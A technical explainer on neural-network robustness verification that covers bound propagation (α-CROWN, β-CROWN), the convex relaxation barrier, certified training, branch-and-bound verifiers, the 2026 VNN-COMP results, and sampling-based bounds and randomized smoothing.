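Verifiers treat the subtraction of one score from the other as one more affine layer, so anything the two scores share cancels before the verifier approximates it. Most verifiers use binary search to find the largest $\epsilon$ for which the proof succeeds, as the online guide *The Verification Problem* describes. They test the value halfway between one that worked and one that failed, then repeat this on the remaining half of the interval.

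The classifier from the opening section has the same two hidden units, $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$, and its margin is $1.5 - h_1 + 2h_2$. Its true robustness radius at (0.3, 0.4) is 0.4. Since $h_1$ has a negative coefficient and $h_2$ a positive one, a lower bound on the margin uses the upper line for $h_1$ and the lower line for $h_2$. The search gives quite different results depending on the method:

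| Method | Largest $\epsilon$ proven |
|---|---|
| Separate interval for each class score | 0.133 |
| Linear bound on the margin, lower line with slope 1 | 0.150 |
| Linear bound on the margin, lower line parallel to the upper line | 0.357 |
| Linear bound on the margin, lower line with slope 0 | 0.400 |

The last row matches the true radius, but in larger networks the search normally returns a robustness bound somewhat below it.

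### Choosing the slopes by optimisation

All three slopes in the table are valid, but one gives a proven radius more than twice as large as another. DeepPoly chooses between slopes 0 and 1 by taking whichever encloses the smaller area between the lines, which means 0 when $u \le -l$ and 1 otherwise. It applies this rule to each neuron separately, so it can choose a slope that is poor for the final bound.

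α-CROWN treats the slopes as adjustable parameters and improves them by gradient ascent on the output bound itself. *Fast and Complete* (2020) used this to speed up a complete verifier by up to five times. Since every slope between 0 and 1 gives a correct bound, the optimiser can stop at any point without making the proof unsound.

For the network $y$, the lower lines give

$$y \ge (\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)\,x_1 + (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)\,x_2$$

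and the smallest value of the right-hand side is $-2\max(\alpha_1, \alpha_2)$. If both slopes start at 0.5, the lower bound is −1. Optimisation moves both slopes to 0, and the bound rises to 0, the true minimum.

The upper bound, however, stays at 3. Both ReLUs have positive coefficients in $y$, so the upper bound uses only their upper lines, whose slopes aren't adjustable.

LeCates and Wu note that α-CROWN underlies the top two tools in both the 2024 and 2025 verification competitions. One of them, α,β-CROWN, also won in 2026.

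### The convex relaxation barrier

A verifier can require both $h \ge 0$ and $h \ge z$ instead of choosing a single lower line. Together with the upper line, these constraints confine the pair $(z, h)$ for each neuron to a triangle. This triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph between $l$ and $u$, so it is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU. Finding the best bound under these constraints is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve reliably.

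In the example, the linear program still gives 3. At $x = (1, 0)$, the values $h_1 = h_2 = 1.5$ satisfy every triangle constraint, even though the real network does not produce them at that input.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that a large family of existing methods, including CROWN and DeepPoly, cannot give tighter bounds than the best relaxation that treats each non-linear function separately. Many researchers had instead worked with the dual problem, which bounds the original from the other side, but they proved that this approach reaches the same limit.

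They then computed this best possible bound on networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs, using a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes and more than 22 years of processor time. The table gives limits on the robust error of a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies or can be made to misclassify by a change within $\epsilon$.

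| Training | $\epsilon$ | Errors found by attack | Range from exact solver, one-hour limit | Upper limit from best relaxation | Upper limit from faster relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| To make bounds tight | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the ordinary network, the true robust error is at most 13.48%, but even the best relaxation can only guarantee that it's below 26.41%. So for about 13% of the test images, the network is robust but no method in the family can prove it. The remaining gap comes mostly from the relaxation, since replacing the faster method with the best one removed less than half of the excess.

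Salman and colleagues also compared robustness radii on ten images from each dataset. On the digits, for networks with ordinary training or training on attacked images, the smallest successful attack they found was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the radius the relaxations could prove. This comparison is weaker evidence than the exact solver's results in the table, because a better attack would also have narrowed the gap and ten images are very few.

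### Constraints on several neurons

The barrier applies to methods that treat each ReLU separately. In the example, the missing information is that $z_1$ and $z_2$ can't both be large, because

$$|z_1| + |z_2| = 2\max(|x_1|, |x_2|) \le 2$$

Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = (z + |z|)/2$, this gives a joint constraint on the two units:

$$h_1 + h_2 \le 0.5(z_1 + z_2) + 1$$

Since $z_1 + z_2 = 2x_1$, the joint constraint gives $y \le x_1 + 1 \le 2$, and the bound of 2 is exact. Adding the two separate upper lines gives the looser bound $y \le x_1 + 2 \le 3$.

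The joint constraint is also a cutting plane, a linear inequality that every real run of the network satisfies but that some points in the relaxation violate. It removes the impossible point with $h_1 = h_2 = 1.5$. Choosing which constraints to add is difficult in a large network, because there are enormously many possible groups of neurons and each added constraint slows the calculation. Ladner and colleagues list two cutting-plane methods, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, among the components of α,β-CROWN.

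*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier while still treating neurons one at a time. It relaxes each ReLU together with the affine function that feeds it, so the constraints can use the neuron's individual inputs as well as their weighted sum. In the example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) \le 1 + x_2$ because $x_1$ is at most 1, and similarly $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) \le 1 - x_2$. Adding the two bounds gives 2, again the exact answer. In experiments, a fast version of the method proved more properties than the strongest possible algorithm limited by the barrier.

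These methods narrow the gap but rarely close it in large networks. Complete verifiers, which the next section covers, close it by splitting the problem into cases.

### Why bounds loosen with depth

Each layer adds its own error, and a loose bound in one layer can increase the error added in later layers. Suppose the example network continues with another unit, $w = \mathrm{ReLU}(y - 2)$. Because $y$ never exceeds 2, $w$ is always 0. But if the verifier has only bounded $y$ between 0 and 3, the input to this ReLU has bounds $l = -2$ and $u = 1$, so the verifier has to treat the neuron as unstable even though it is always off. The ReLU's upper line gives $w \le y/3$, which allows $w$ to be as large as 1. Interval propagation gives an even looser bound, allowing $w$ to reach 2.

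Interval bounds loosen even without ReLUs. Suppose a layer maps $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_1 + x_2,\ x_1 - x_2)$, with both inputs in [−1, 1]. Applying it twice gives $(2x_1, 2x_2)$, so the true range of each output is [−2, 2]. Intervals give [−4, 4], because the absolute values in the formula discard the cancellation. After ten such layers, the intervals are 32 times too wide. Linear relaxation stays exact here, since it only approximates the non-linear functions.

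### What softmax and attention add

Attention layers make transformers, the architecture behind most language models, harder to bound. An attention layer compares positions in the text by multiplying lists of numbers called queries and keys, converts the scores to weights, and uses the weights to average other lists of numbers called values. These steps involve two matrix products and a softmax (*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, 2026).

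An affine layer multiplies an uncertain number by a fixed weight, which is a linear operation. In attention, both factors depend on the input, so the verifier has to relax each product as well. If a query and a key are the same unknown number between −1 and 1, their product is a square and can't be negative, but interval arithmetic gives it a lower bound of −1.

Softmax turns the scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$ into positive weights that sum to 1:

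$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{s_r}}$$

Every weight depends on every score, so bounding the weights separately loses the fact that they sum to 1. For example, if there are two positions with scores between −1 and 1, each weight lies between about 0.12 and 0.88. If both positions hold the value 1, their weighted average is exactly 1, but separate bounds on the weights only show that it lies between about 0.24 and 1.76.

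*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) avoids this by bounding the weighted average directly, given a range for each score. The average reaches its exact minimum when each score is at one end of its range, because raising one score always moves the average towards the value at that position. The resulting bound is as tight as the score ranges allow. But the method treats the scores as independent, whereas in a transformer they depend on the same input, so the error from the earlier steps remains.

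### Certified training

Another way to get tighter bounds is to train the network so that it is easier to bound. Ordinary training lowers the loss on each training example. Certified training lowers an upper limit on the worst loss anywhere in the perturbation region around the example, which it computes from the lower bounds $\underline{m}$ on the margins:

$$\max_{x' \in \text{region}} \mathcal{L}(f(x'), y)\ \le\ \mathcal{L}(-\underline{m}, y)$$

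The formulas for the bounds are differentiable almost everywhere, so training can adjust the weights to improve the bounds. The last row of the digit table shows the effect of similar training with a linear relaxation. The exact solver finished every image for that network within its time limit.

Most recent methods use intervals during training, even though intervals are the loosest bounds available. According to the monograph by Singh and colleagues, an imprecise verifier restricts the network too much and lowers its ordinary accuracy, but a precise one makes the training problem so complicated that the result is often poor. The verifier also has to run at every training step, so speed matters a great deal.

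Newer methods relax the restriction. SABR propagates a smaller box, placed where an attack is most damaging, and MTL-IBP averages the certified loss with the loss on attacked inputs. SABR's training loss is no longer a guaranteed upper limit, but this doesn't affect the final proofs because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

Training for tight bounds can greatly reduce accuracy on unaltered images. Salman and colleagues' digit classifier misclassified 2.05% of these images after ordinary training. When trained for tight bounds, the same architecture misclassified 4.09% at $\epsilon = 0.1$, 15.72% at 0.2 and 39.22% at 0.3.

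Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that methods should not be compared by a single pair of ordinary and certified accuracies, because each method can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy. Instead, they ran 300 training trials for each method on each benchmark and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. The images came from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

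Better tuning helped considerably. On CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 2/255$, the older method CROWN-IBP gained nearly 6% in ordinary accuracy over the best published result, and SABR gained more than 1% in both accuracies. On Tiny ImageNet, MTL-IBP gained about 2% in both. But at the larger radius of 8/255, all the methods performed similarly, and plain interval training from 2018 was still among the best when ordinary accuracy mattered more. Much of the apparent progress at that radius therefore probably came from tuning.

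The search limits set by Kaulen and colleagues also give an idea of how much ordinary accuracy networks lose in exchange for certified robustness. At 8/255, they considered a network worth examining if it had at least 40% ordinary accuracy and 25% certified accuracy, on a dataset where ordinary classifiers exceed 90% accuracy.

Even these comparisons are somewhat optimistic, because Kaulen and colleagues tuned settings on the test images, as is common in the field, to keep their results comparable. When they tuned on separate images instead, every method they tested on CIFAR-10 had worse trade-offs.

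Networks trained this way are easier to verify, but verifying them still takes a long time. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, checking the selected MTL-IBP networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,311 hours. A limit of 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours and left the comparison between methods unchanged.

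## Exact verification by splitting into cases

The relaxations in the previous section can't prove that the output of the small example network,

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2), \qquad z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2,$$

stays below 2.5 when both inputs lie in [−1, 1]. The true maximum is 2, but relaxing each ReLU separately gives a bound of 3. An exact verifier closes this gap by splitting the problem into cases. If $z_1$ is negative, the first ReLU is exactly 0, and if $z_1$ is positive, it is exactly $z_1$. Either way, that ReLU no longer needs a relaxation.

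| Case | $y$ in this case | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$ | 3 | Split on $z_1$ |
| $z_1 \le 0$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$ | 2 | Proven |
| $z_1 \ge 0$ | $z_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$ | 3 | Split on $z_2$ |
| $z_1 \ge 0,\ z_2 \le 0$ | $z_1$ | 2 | Proven |
| $z_1 \ge 0,\ z_2 \ge 0$ | $2x_1$ | 2 | Proven |

The three proven cases cover every input, so the property holds. Two ReLUs have four possible sign patterns, but the proof needed only three cases because the case with negative $z_1$ needed no further split. A network with 300 ReLUs has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ sign patterns, so a verifier can finish only if it proves large groups of them together.

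### Why no known method is always fast

Such reductions in work aren't guaranteed, because ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In one such puzzle, 3-SAT, each clause joins three true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or". The task is to determine whether some assignment of values makes every clause true.

Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark, SAT ReLU, that turns random 3-SAT formulas into networks. A formula with $v$ variables and $c$ clauses becomes a network with $v$ inputs between 0 and 1, a single hidden layer of $c + 2v$ ReLUs and two outputs. One encoding of this size gives each clause its own ReLU. For "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$", that ReLU is

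$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_1 - x_2)$$

If every input is 0 or 1, this equals 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. The outputs are then

$$o_1 = 1 - \sum_{\text{clauses}} \mathrm{ReLU}(\dots), \qquad o_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{v} \big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - 1)\big]$$

Each term of $o_2$ is zero when $x_i$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. So an input with $o_1 \ge 1$ and $o_2 \le 0$ exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that can decide whether such an input exists can therefore decide whether the formula is solvable.

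The problem is also no harder than puzzles of this kind. The network is linear on any fixed sign pattern, so given the sign pattern of a counterexample, a linear program can confirm the counterexample in polynomial time. With the earlier hardness result, this makes deciding whether a counterexample exists NP-complete. A verifier that decided this in polynomial time for every ReLU network would give a polynomial-time method for every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

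This result concerns only the worst case. Four tools in the 2026 competition solved all 100 SAT ReLU instances, some with up to 100 variables, but ordinary SAT solvers can easily solve random formulas of that size. The encoding also shows that a network with only one hidden layer can be hard to verify.

### Reluplex

Reluplex (Katz et al., 2017) extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to handle ReLUs. Each ReLU gets one variable for its input $z$ and another for its output $h$. The affine layers become linear equations, and the negated property becomes another linear constraint ($h_1 + h_2 \ge 2.5$ in the example). The simplex method looks for values that satisfy all of these, ignoring whether each $h$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. Reluplex then corrects any pair of $z$ and $h$ values that violates this equality.

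Suppose the search arrives at the input (1, 1), where $z_1 = 2$ and $z_2 = 0$, with $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 0.5$. The linear constraints hold, but $h_2$ should be 0. Reluplex can repair this by raising $z_2$ to 0.5. But $z_1 + z_2$ equals $2x_1$, which can't exceed 2, so $z_1$ has to drop to 1.5 and no longer matches $h_1$. Repairs like these can keep undoing each other indefinitely, so once Reluplex has repaired the same ReLU more than a set number of times, it splits into cases on the sign of that ReLU's input.

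The search ends with a counterexample as soon as it finds values that satisfy the linear constraints and give every ReLU the correct output for its input. It ends with a proof once it has shown that the linear constraints have no solution in any of the cases. Delaying splits helps because many ReLUs never need to be split.

### Mixed-integer programming

Another approach is to hand the whole problem to a general optimisation solver. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each ReLU whose input has bounds $l < 0 < u$, the encoding adds a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1:

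$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,a, \qquad h \le z - l(1 - a)$$

Setting $a = 0$ forces $h = 0$ and $z \le 0$, while $a = 1$ forces $h = z$ and $z \ge 0$. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly. To check the example property, the solver maximises $h_1 + h_2$.

The solver first lets each $a$ take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the constraints into the triangle relaxation from the previous section. In the example, it may find $a_1 = a_2 = 0.75$ at the input (1, 0), again giving a bound of 3. It then picks a variable with a fractional value, creates one case with $a = 0$ and another with $a = 1$, and repeats. It chooses the variable using general-purpose rules, often by estimating how much each split would improve the bound. The solver can stop with a proof once the bound in every remaining case is below 2.5, or with a counterexample once it finds an input that reaches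 2.5.

Bound propagation helps this method because tighter values of $l$ and $u$ shrink the triangles. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN still uses a mixed-integer program for smaller networks, with bounds that α-CROWN has already tightened.

### Branch and bound with β-CROWN

Mixed-integer solvers also branch and bound, but they solve a linear program for each case, which becomes slow in large networks. Most of the leading verifiers use bound propagation instead. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, give the basic procedure:

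1. Take a case from the queue, which initially contains only the whole problem.
2. Compute a guaranteed lower bound on the margin by which the property holds, such as $2.5 - y$.
3. If the bound is positive, the case is proven.
4. If it isn't, choose a ReLU whose sign is still open and add its two cases to the queue.
5. If the bound is negative and every ReLU already has a fixed sign, report that the property is false.

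The property is proven once the queue is empty. Tools usually run an attack first, so they find many counterexamples without splitting.

Ordinary bound propagation has no way to use a condition like $z_1 \ge 0$ beyond treating that ReLU as linear. β-CROWN adds the condition to the bound itself. Consider the lower bound on $y$ in the last case of the first table, where both ReLUs are positive and $y = 2x_1$. Over the whole square, $2x_1$ can be as low as −2, but no input with a negative $x_1$ belongs to this case. For any $\beta_1, \beta_2 \ge 0$, every input in the case satisfies

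$$y \ \ge\ 2x_1 - \beta_1(x_1 + x_2) - \beta_2(x_1 - x_2)$$

because both subtracted terms are non-negative there. With $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 1$, the right-hand side is 0 everywhere, and the lower bound rises from −2 to 0, the exact minimum. The verifier tunes the β values by gradient ascent, just as α-CROWN tunes its slopes. These calculations suit graphics processors (GPUs), which can bound many cases at once.

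A verifier can split the range of an input instead of the sign of a ReLU. If we cut the range of $x_1$ in half, the bound on $y$ is 1.33 for the lower half and 2.67 for the upper half. Cutting the upper half again gives 1.8 and 2.4, which completes the proof in three cases. Cutting the range of $x_2$ the same way takes four cases. Input splitting works well for networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, which have five. But a network that takes images has thousands of inputs, and halving the range of one pixel usually changes the bound very little. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research organisation CEA-List, splits inputs on smaller problems and ReLUs in larger networks.

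### Choosing what to split

If a neuron barely affects the output, splitting on it produces two cases that are each about as hard as the original, so the verifier doubles its work with almost no progress. A bad choice near the start is especially wasteful because all the later cases inherit it.

*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to choose which neuron to split. BaBSR quickly estimates how much splitting each undecided neuron would help. Filtered Smart Branching (FSB), the standard choice in α,β-CROWN, uses those estimates to pick a shortlist, then tries each split on the list and computes the resulting bounds. Davis and colleagues also simulate a second split after each candidate. This takes a lot of computation, so they only do it near the top of the search.

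Their scoring rule also rewards balance. If a split fixes the signs of $a$ other neurons in one case and $b$ in the other, its score in Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, is

$$\frac{ab}{a + b + 1}$$

A split that fixes nine neurons in one case and one in the other scores about 0.8, while a split that fixes five in each scores about 2.3. Both fix ten in total, but the unbalanced split leaves one case nearly as hard as the original problem.

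On 235 difficult properties defined by activation patterns, this raised the number that Marabou solved with BaBSR from 30 to 47. Changing the depth setting from five to four or six reduced the number to 36, so some of the improvement may come from a lucky choice of depth. The extra work also slows down easy problems. The time for one easy instance rose from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, while the time for a hard one fell from 538 to 66 seconds.

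The improvement in α,β-CROWN was smaller. For proofs that needed branch and bound, the average speedup was 15% to 24%, depending on the network, but the method solved only two more of the 1,072 instances than FSB did. Many of the unsolved instances probably needed far more time than the speedup saved. One more level of splitting can double the number of cases, while a verifier that takes 20% less time per case can process only 25% more cases in the same time.

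Ren and colleagues instead save time by skipping levels. The bound on the margin usually rises with each split, so their method estimates how many splits will make it positive and goes straight to that level. If the bound starts at −6 and reaches −4 after two splits, the method next tries the case with six splits. If it has overshot, it searches backwards for the first level with a positive bound.

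The better of the two variants reduced average running time by 17% to 29% compared with α,β-CROWN on 500 problems, though in the worst case it was 16.7% slower. It proved 373 properties, compared with 364 for α,β-CROWN. The tests ran only on CPUs, so they don't show how much time the method would save on a GPU.

The order in which a verifier visits cases also matters, though much less for proving a property than for disproving one, because a proof has to cover every case. In the same tests, a tool called Oliva, which visits first the cases most likely to contain a counterexample, disproved 44 properties, while α,β-CROWN disproved seven. But Oliva proved only 284 properties.

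### ACAS Xu, then and now

The leading verifiers now routinely check the ACAS Xu properties, some of which originally took days. Ladner and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and a new tool called Vibecheck each solved all 186 instances within the time limit of about two minutes, proving 139 and disproving 47. PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds on each of the first 45 instances in the published list of running times, all of which it proved.

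Those three tools ran on GPUs, which accounts for part of the improvement. But nnenum used only CPUs and still solved 183 instances within the same limit, with one result that the organisers counted as incorrect, so better algorithms must account for much of the improvement.

### The 2026 competition

Teams could choose between equally priced cloud machines, with either 64 virtual processors and no GPU or fewer processors and one GPU. Ten tools ran on a machine with an A10G GPU and three on the machine without one. The report lists thirteen tools but eleven teams, apparently because Stony Brook University and Vanderbilt University each entered two tools.

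A tool received 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, nothing for a timeout or "unknown", and −150 for an incorrect result. Tools got no extra points for speed. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark got 100, which gave a benchmark with 12 instances the same weight as one with 1,080.

The regular track contained the 24 benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for, with 3,373 instances in total. The extended track contained the other six, with 245 instances. The table shows the five highest-ranked tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that placed ninth.

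| Tool | Regular score (of 2,400) | Extended score (of 600) | Proven, regular | Disproven, regular | Counted as incorrect, regular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 600.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 574.0 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 478.0 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | – | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 271.3 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
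| SuperSimple | 665.3 | – | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

SuperSimple runs a standard attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits into cases. It still found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN, but only 27% as many proofs. Some of that difference comes from SuperSimple's slower hardware and from networks on which it solved nothing, but the results suggest that case splitting matters much more for proofs than for finding counterexamples.

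Penalties affected the ranking. NeuralSAT solved 89% of the safeNLP instances but scored zero on that benchmark because 86 of its results counted as incorrect. Without its penalties there and on SoundnessBench, it would have finished ahead of PyRAT. Incorrect results include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate, which placed last with 955 incorrect results, had a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

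Developers at Stony Brook wrote Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Vibecheck's clean record is encouraging, but the competition can expose a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or the benchmark's designers already know the answer.

### How much of each benchmark the tools solved

α,β-CROWN solved every instance in 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks, including ACAS Xu, safeNLP and the component-lifetime networks from Collins Aerospace. The following table gives the shares that the three leading tools solved on the other 11.

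| Benchmark | Networks | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Small vision transformers | 200 | 61.5% | 55.5% | 35.0% |
| Challenging certified training | Classifiers trained for robustness | 60 | 63.3% | 55.0% | 26.7% |
| Traffic signs | Classifiers with mostly two-valued weights | 45 | 80.0% | 48.9% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Classifiers with 100 classes | 200 | 80.0% | 79.0% | 59.5% |
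| CORA | Classifiers, with a short time limit | 180 | 84.4% | 84.4% | 83.3% |
| TinyImageNet | Classifier with 200 classes | 200 | 88.5% | 89.0% | 55.0% |
| YOLO | Object detector | 72 | 91.7% | 88.9% | 69.4% |
| cGAN | Image generators | 21 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| SoundnessBench | Synthetic tests of verifiers | 60 | 98.3% | 88.3% | 35.0% |
| ML4ACOPF | Power-grid predictors | 69 | 98.6% | 95.7% | 58.0% |
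| MetaRoom | Classifiers under camera movement | 100 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.0% |

An instance can be solved by finding a counterexample, so a high share of solved instances doesn't mean that the networks are safe. On the traffic-sign benchmark, all 36 of α,β-CROWN's results were counterexamples, and no tool proved any property. On safeNLP, α,β-CROWN disproved 662 of 1,080 properties.

The shares also depend on how designers chose the instances. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed the images that basic CROWN could verify. The certified-training benchmark deliberately includes many slow instances, 18 of which α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. The designer drew these instances from 60,000 properties, only 5% of which had timed out.

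On the ViT benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT's result needs an independent check. The benchmark's designers had removed almost all images with known counterexamples, so false proofs may go undetected, and ten of ACT's results elsewhere were counted as incorrect.

In the extended track, α,β-CROWN received credit for all 245 instances. It disproved all 50 monotonicity properties of the ACAS Xu networks, as did three other tools. On a cruise-control benchmark with 50 instances, it claimed 34 proofs, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples. These add up to 51, so tools must have earned points for opposite answers on at least one instance. The rules allow this when a counterexample is within a small numerical tolerance.

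### Comparison with 2025

The scoring and hardware options were the same a year earlier. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) list seven tools that completed the evaluation, on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. The ranking, from first to last, was α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox.

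α,β-CROWN and PyRAT kept their places in 2026, but NeuralSAT fell from second to fourth. Both reports list the same version of its code, so the drop probably reflects stronger competitors, new benchmarks and penalties rather than a worse tool. PyRAT, meanwhile, moved from the processor-only machine to one with a GPU.

The total scores from the two years can't measure progress, because they cover different benchmarks and each score depends on the best competitor. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

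### What makes a network hard to verify

The largest network in the competition is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. LSNC-ReLU, a benchmark on the stability of a small drone controller, is listed with only 275 parameters and six inputs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 of its instances, but no other tool proved any.

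The number of parameters affects how much computation each bound takes, but the number of cases depends mainly on how many neurons have an undecided sign and how much those neurons affect the property. Some VGG16 properties allow only a single pixel to vary, which leaves most neurons' signs fixed. The stability properties cover wide regions of the controller's possible states.

The example network behaves the same way. If each input can move by up to 0.2 from (0.5, 0), both $z_1$ and $z_2$ stay positive, and a single linear bound is exact. If the inputs can move by more than 0.25, $z_1$ and $z_2$ could each be positive or negative, so the verifier may have to split into cases even though the network hasn't changed.

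The ReLUSplitter benchmark contains real networks rewritten to have more undecided neurons while computing the same function. The rewriting makes a property harder to prove without changing whether it holds.

Training also affects how often verification times out. In the certified-training data, a CIFAR-10 classifier had a timeout rate of 6.6% at a radius of 2/255, and a wider version had a rate of 14.3%. At 8/255, a much larger region, both versions had rates of only about 1.3%, because they had been trained for that radius, which made them easier to verify but less accurate.

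Transformers remain difficult to verify even at very small sizes. The two in the ViT benchmark have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, two or three layers and about 60% accuracy. Their designers replaced the usual normalisation layers with a simpler kind. The pixel changes tested are at most 1/255. A language model with 4 billion parameters is more than 50,000 times as large as either transformer.

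## Robustness guarantees from random sampling

Random sampling avoids the heavy computation that exact proofs require. An evaluator runs the model on randomly altered inputs, counts the failures and calculates a bound on the failure rate. The calculation doesn't involve the weights, so it works the same way for a model with 300 neurons as for one with billions of parameters. However, the bound holds only with a stated confidence.

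### From a count to a bound

Suppose a model passes 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of such a clean run is $(1-p)^{300}$. At a failure rate of 1% this is about 4.9%, and at higher rates it is lower still. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run has a probability of exactly 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.99\%$$

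The 95% refers to the procedure. If many evaluators used it on many models, at most 5% of them would report a bound below the true failure rate. After $n$ trials without a failure, the bound is roughly $3/n$, so showing that failures occur less than once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

The Clopper-Pearson interval extends this to any number of failures. After $k$ failures in $n$ trials, the upper limit is the value of $p$ that solves

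$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. Three failures in 300 trials give an upper limit of about 2.6%. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use the two-sided version, which divides $\alpha$ between an upper and a lower limit. With no failures in 300 trials, its upper limit is 1.2%. The lower limit stays at zero until the first failure turns up, which is a serious weakness when failures are rare.

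The 300 probabilities can be multiplied together only if the trials are independent. Three hundred consecutive frames from one video nearly repeat the same trial, so finding no failures among them is much weaker evidence. The formula also does not hold if developers have already adjusted the model to pass those particular inputs.

The choice of input distribution matters just as much, because the bound applies only to inputs drawn from it. The classifier from the opening section fails about 1.8% of the time when each input moves by up to 0.5 from (0.3, 0.4) and the two errors are independent and uniform. If a single fault instead shifts both inputs by the same amount, over the same range, the same classifier fails whenever the shift exceeds 0.4, which happens 10% of the time.

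### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses random noise to guarantee robustness against every small perturbation, but the guarantee applies to a new classifier that replaces the original. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the version of this guarantee that later work builds on in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

The method starts from any base classifier $f$. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ chooses most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input:

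$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ P(f(x + \varepsilon) = c), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability of the most common class. If $p_A$ is above one half, $g$ gives the same answer at every point within an $L_2$ distance of

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

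To see why this holds, we can picture the noise as a cloud of points around $x$, 99% of which $f$ assigns to class A. Moving the input by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud. The base classifier that loses the most points from class A is the one that assigns A to the points the cloud moves away from and another class to the points it moves towards. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, the ratio of their densities depends only on the position along $\delta$, so this worst classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$.

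For A to hold 99% of the original cloud, the boundary must lie 2.33 standard deviations ahead of $x$, at a distance of 1.16. After the move, the share of votes for A is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

A move of 1.0 leaves A with 63% of the votes, and a move of 1.16 leaves it with half. Any other base classifier with the same $p_A$ keeps at least as many votes, so the guarantee holds without any assumption about how $f$ works. An evaluator who knows only $p_A$ cannot guarantee a larger radius, because $f$ could be the flat-boundary classifier.

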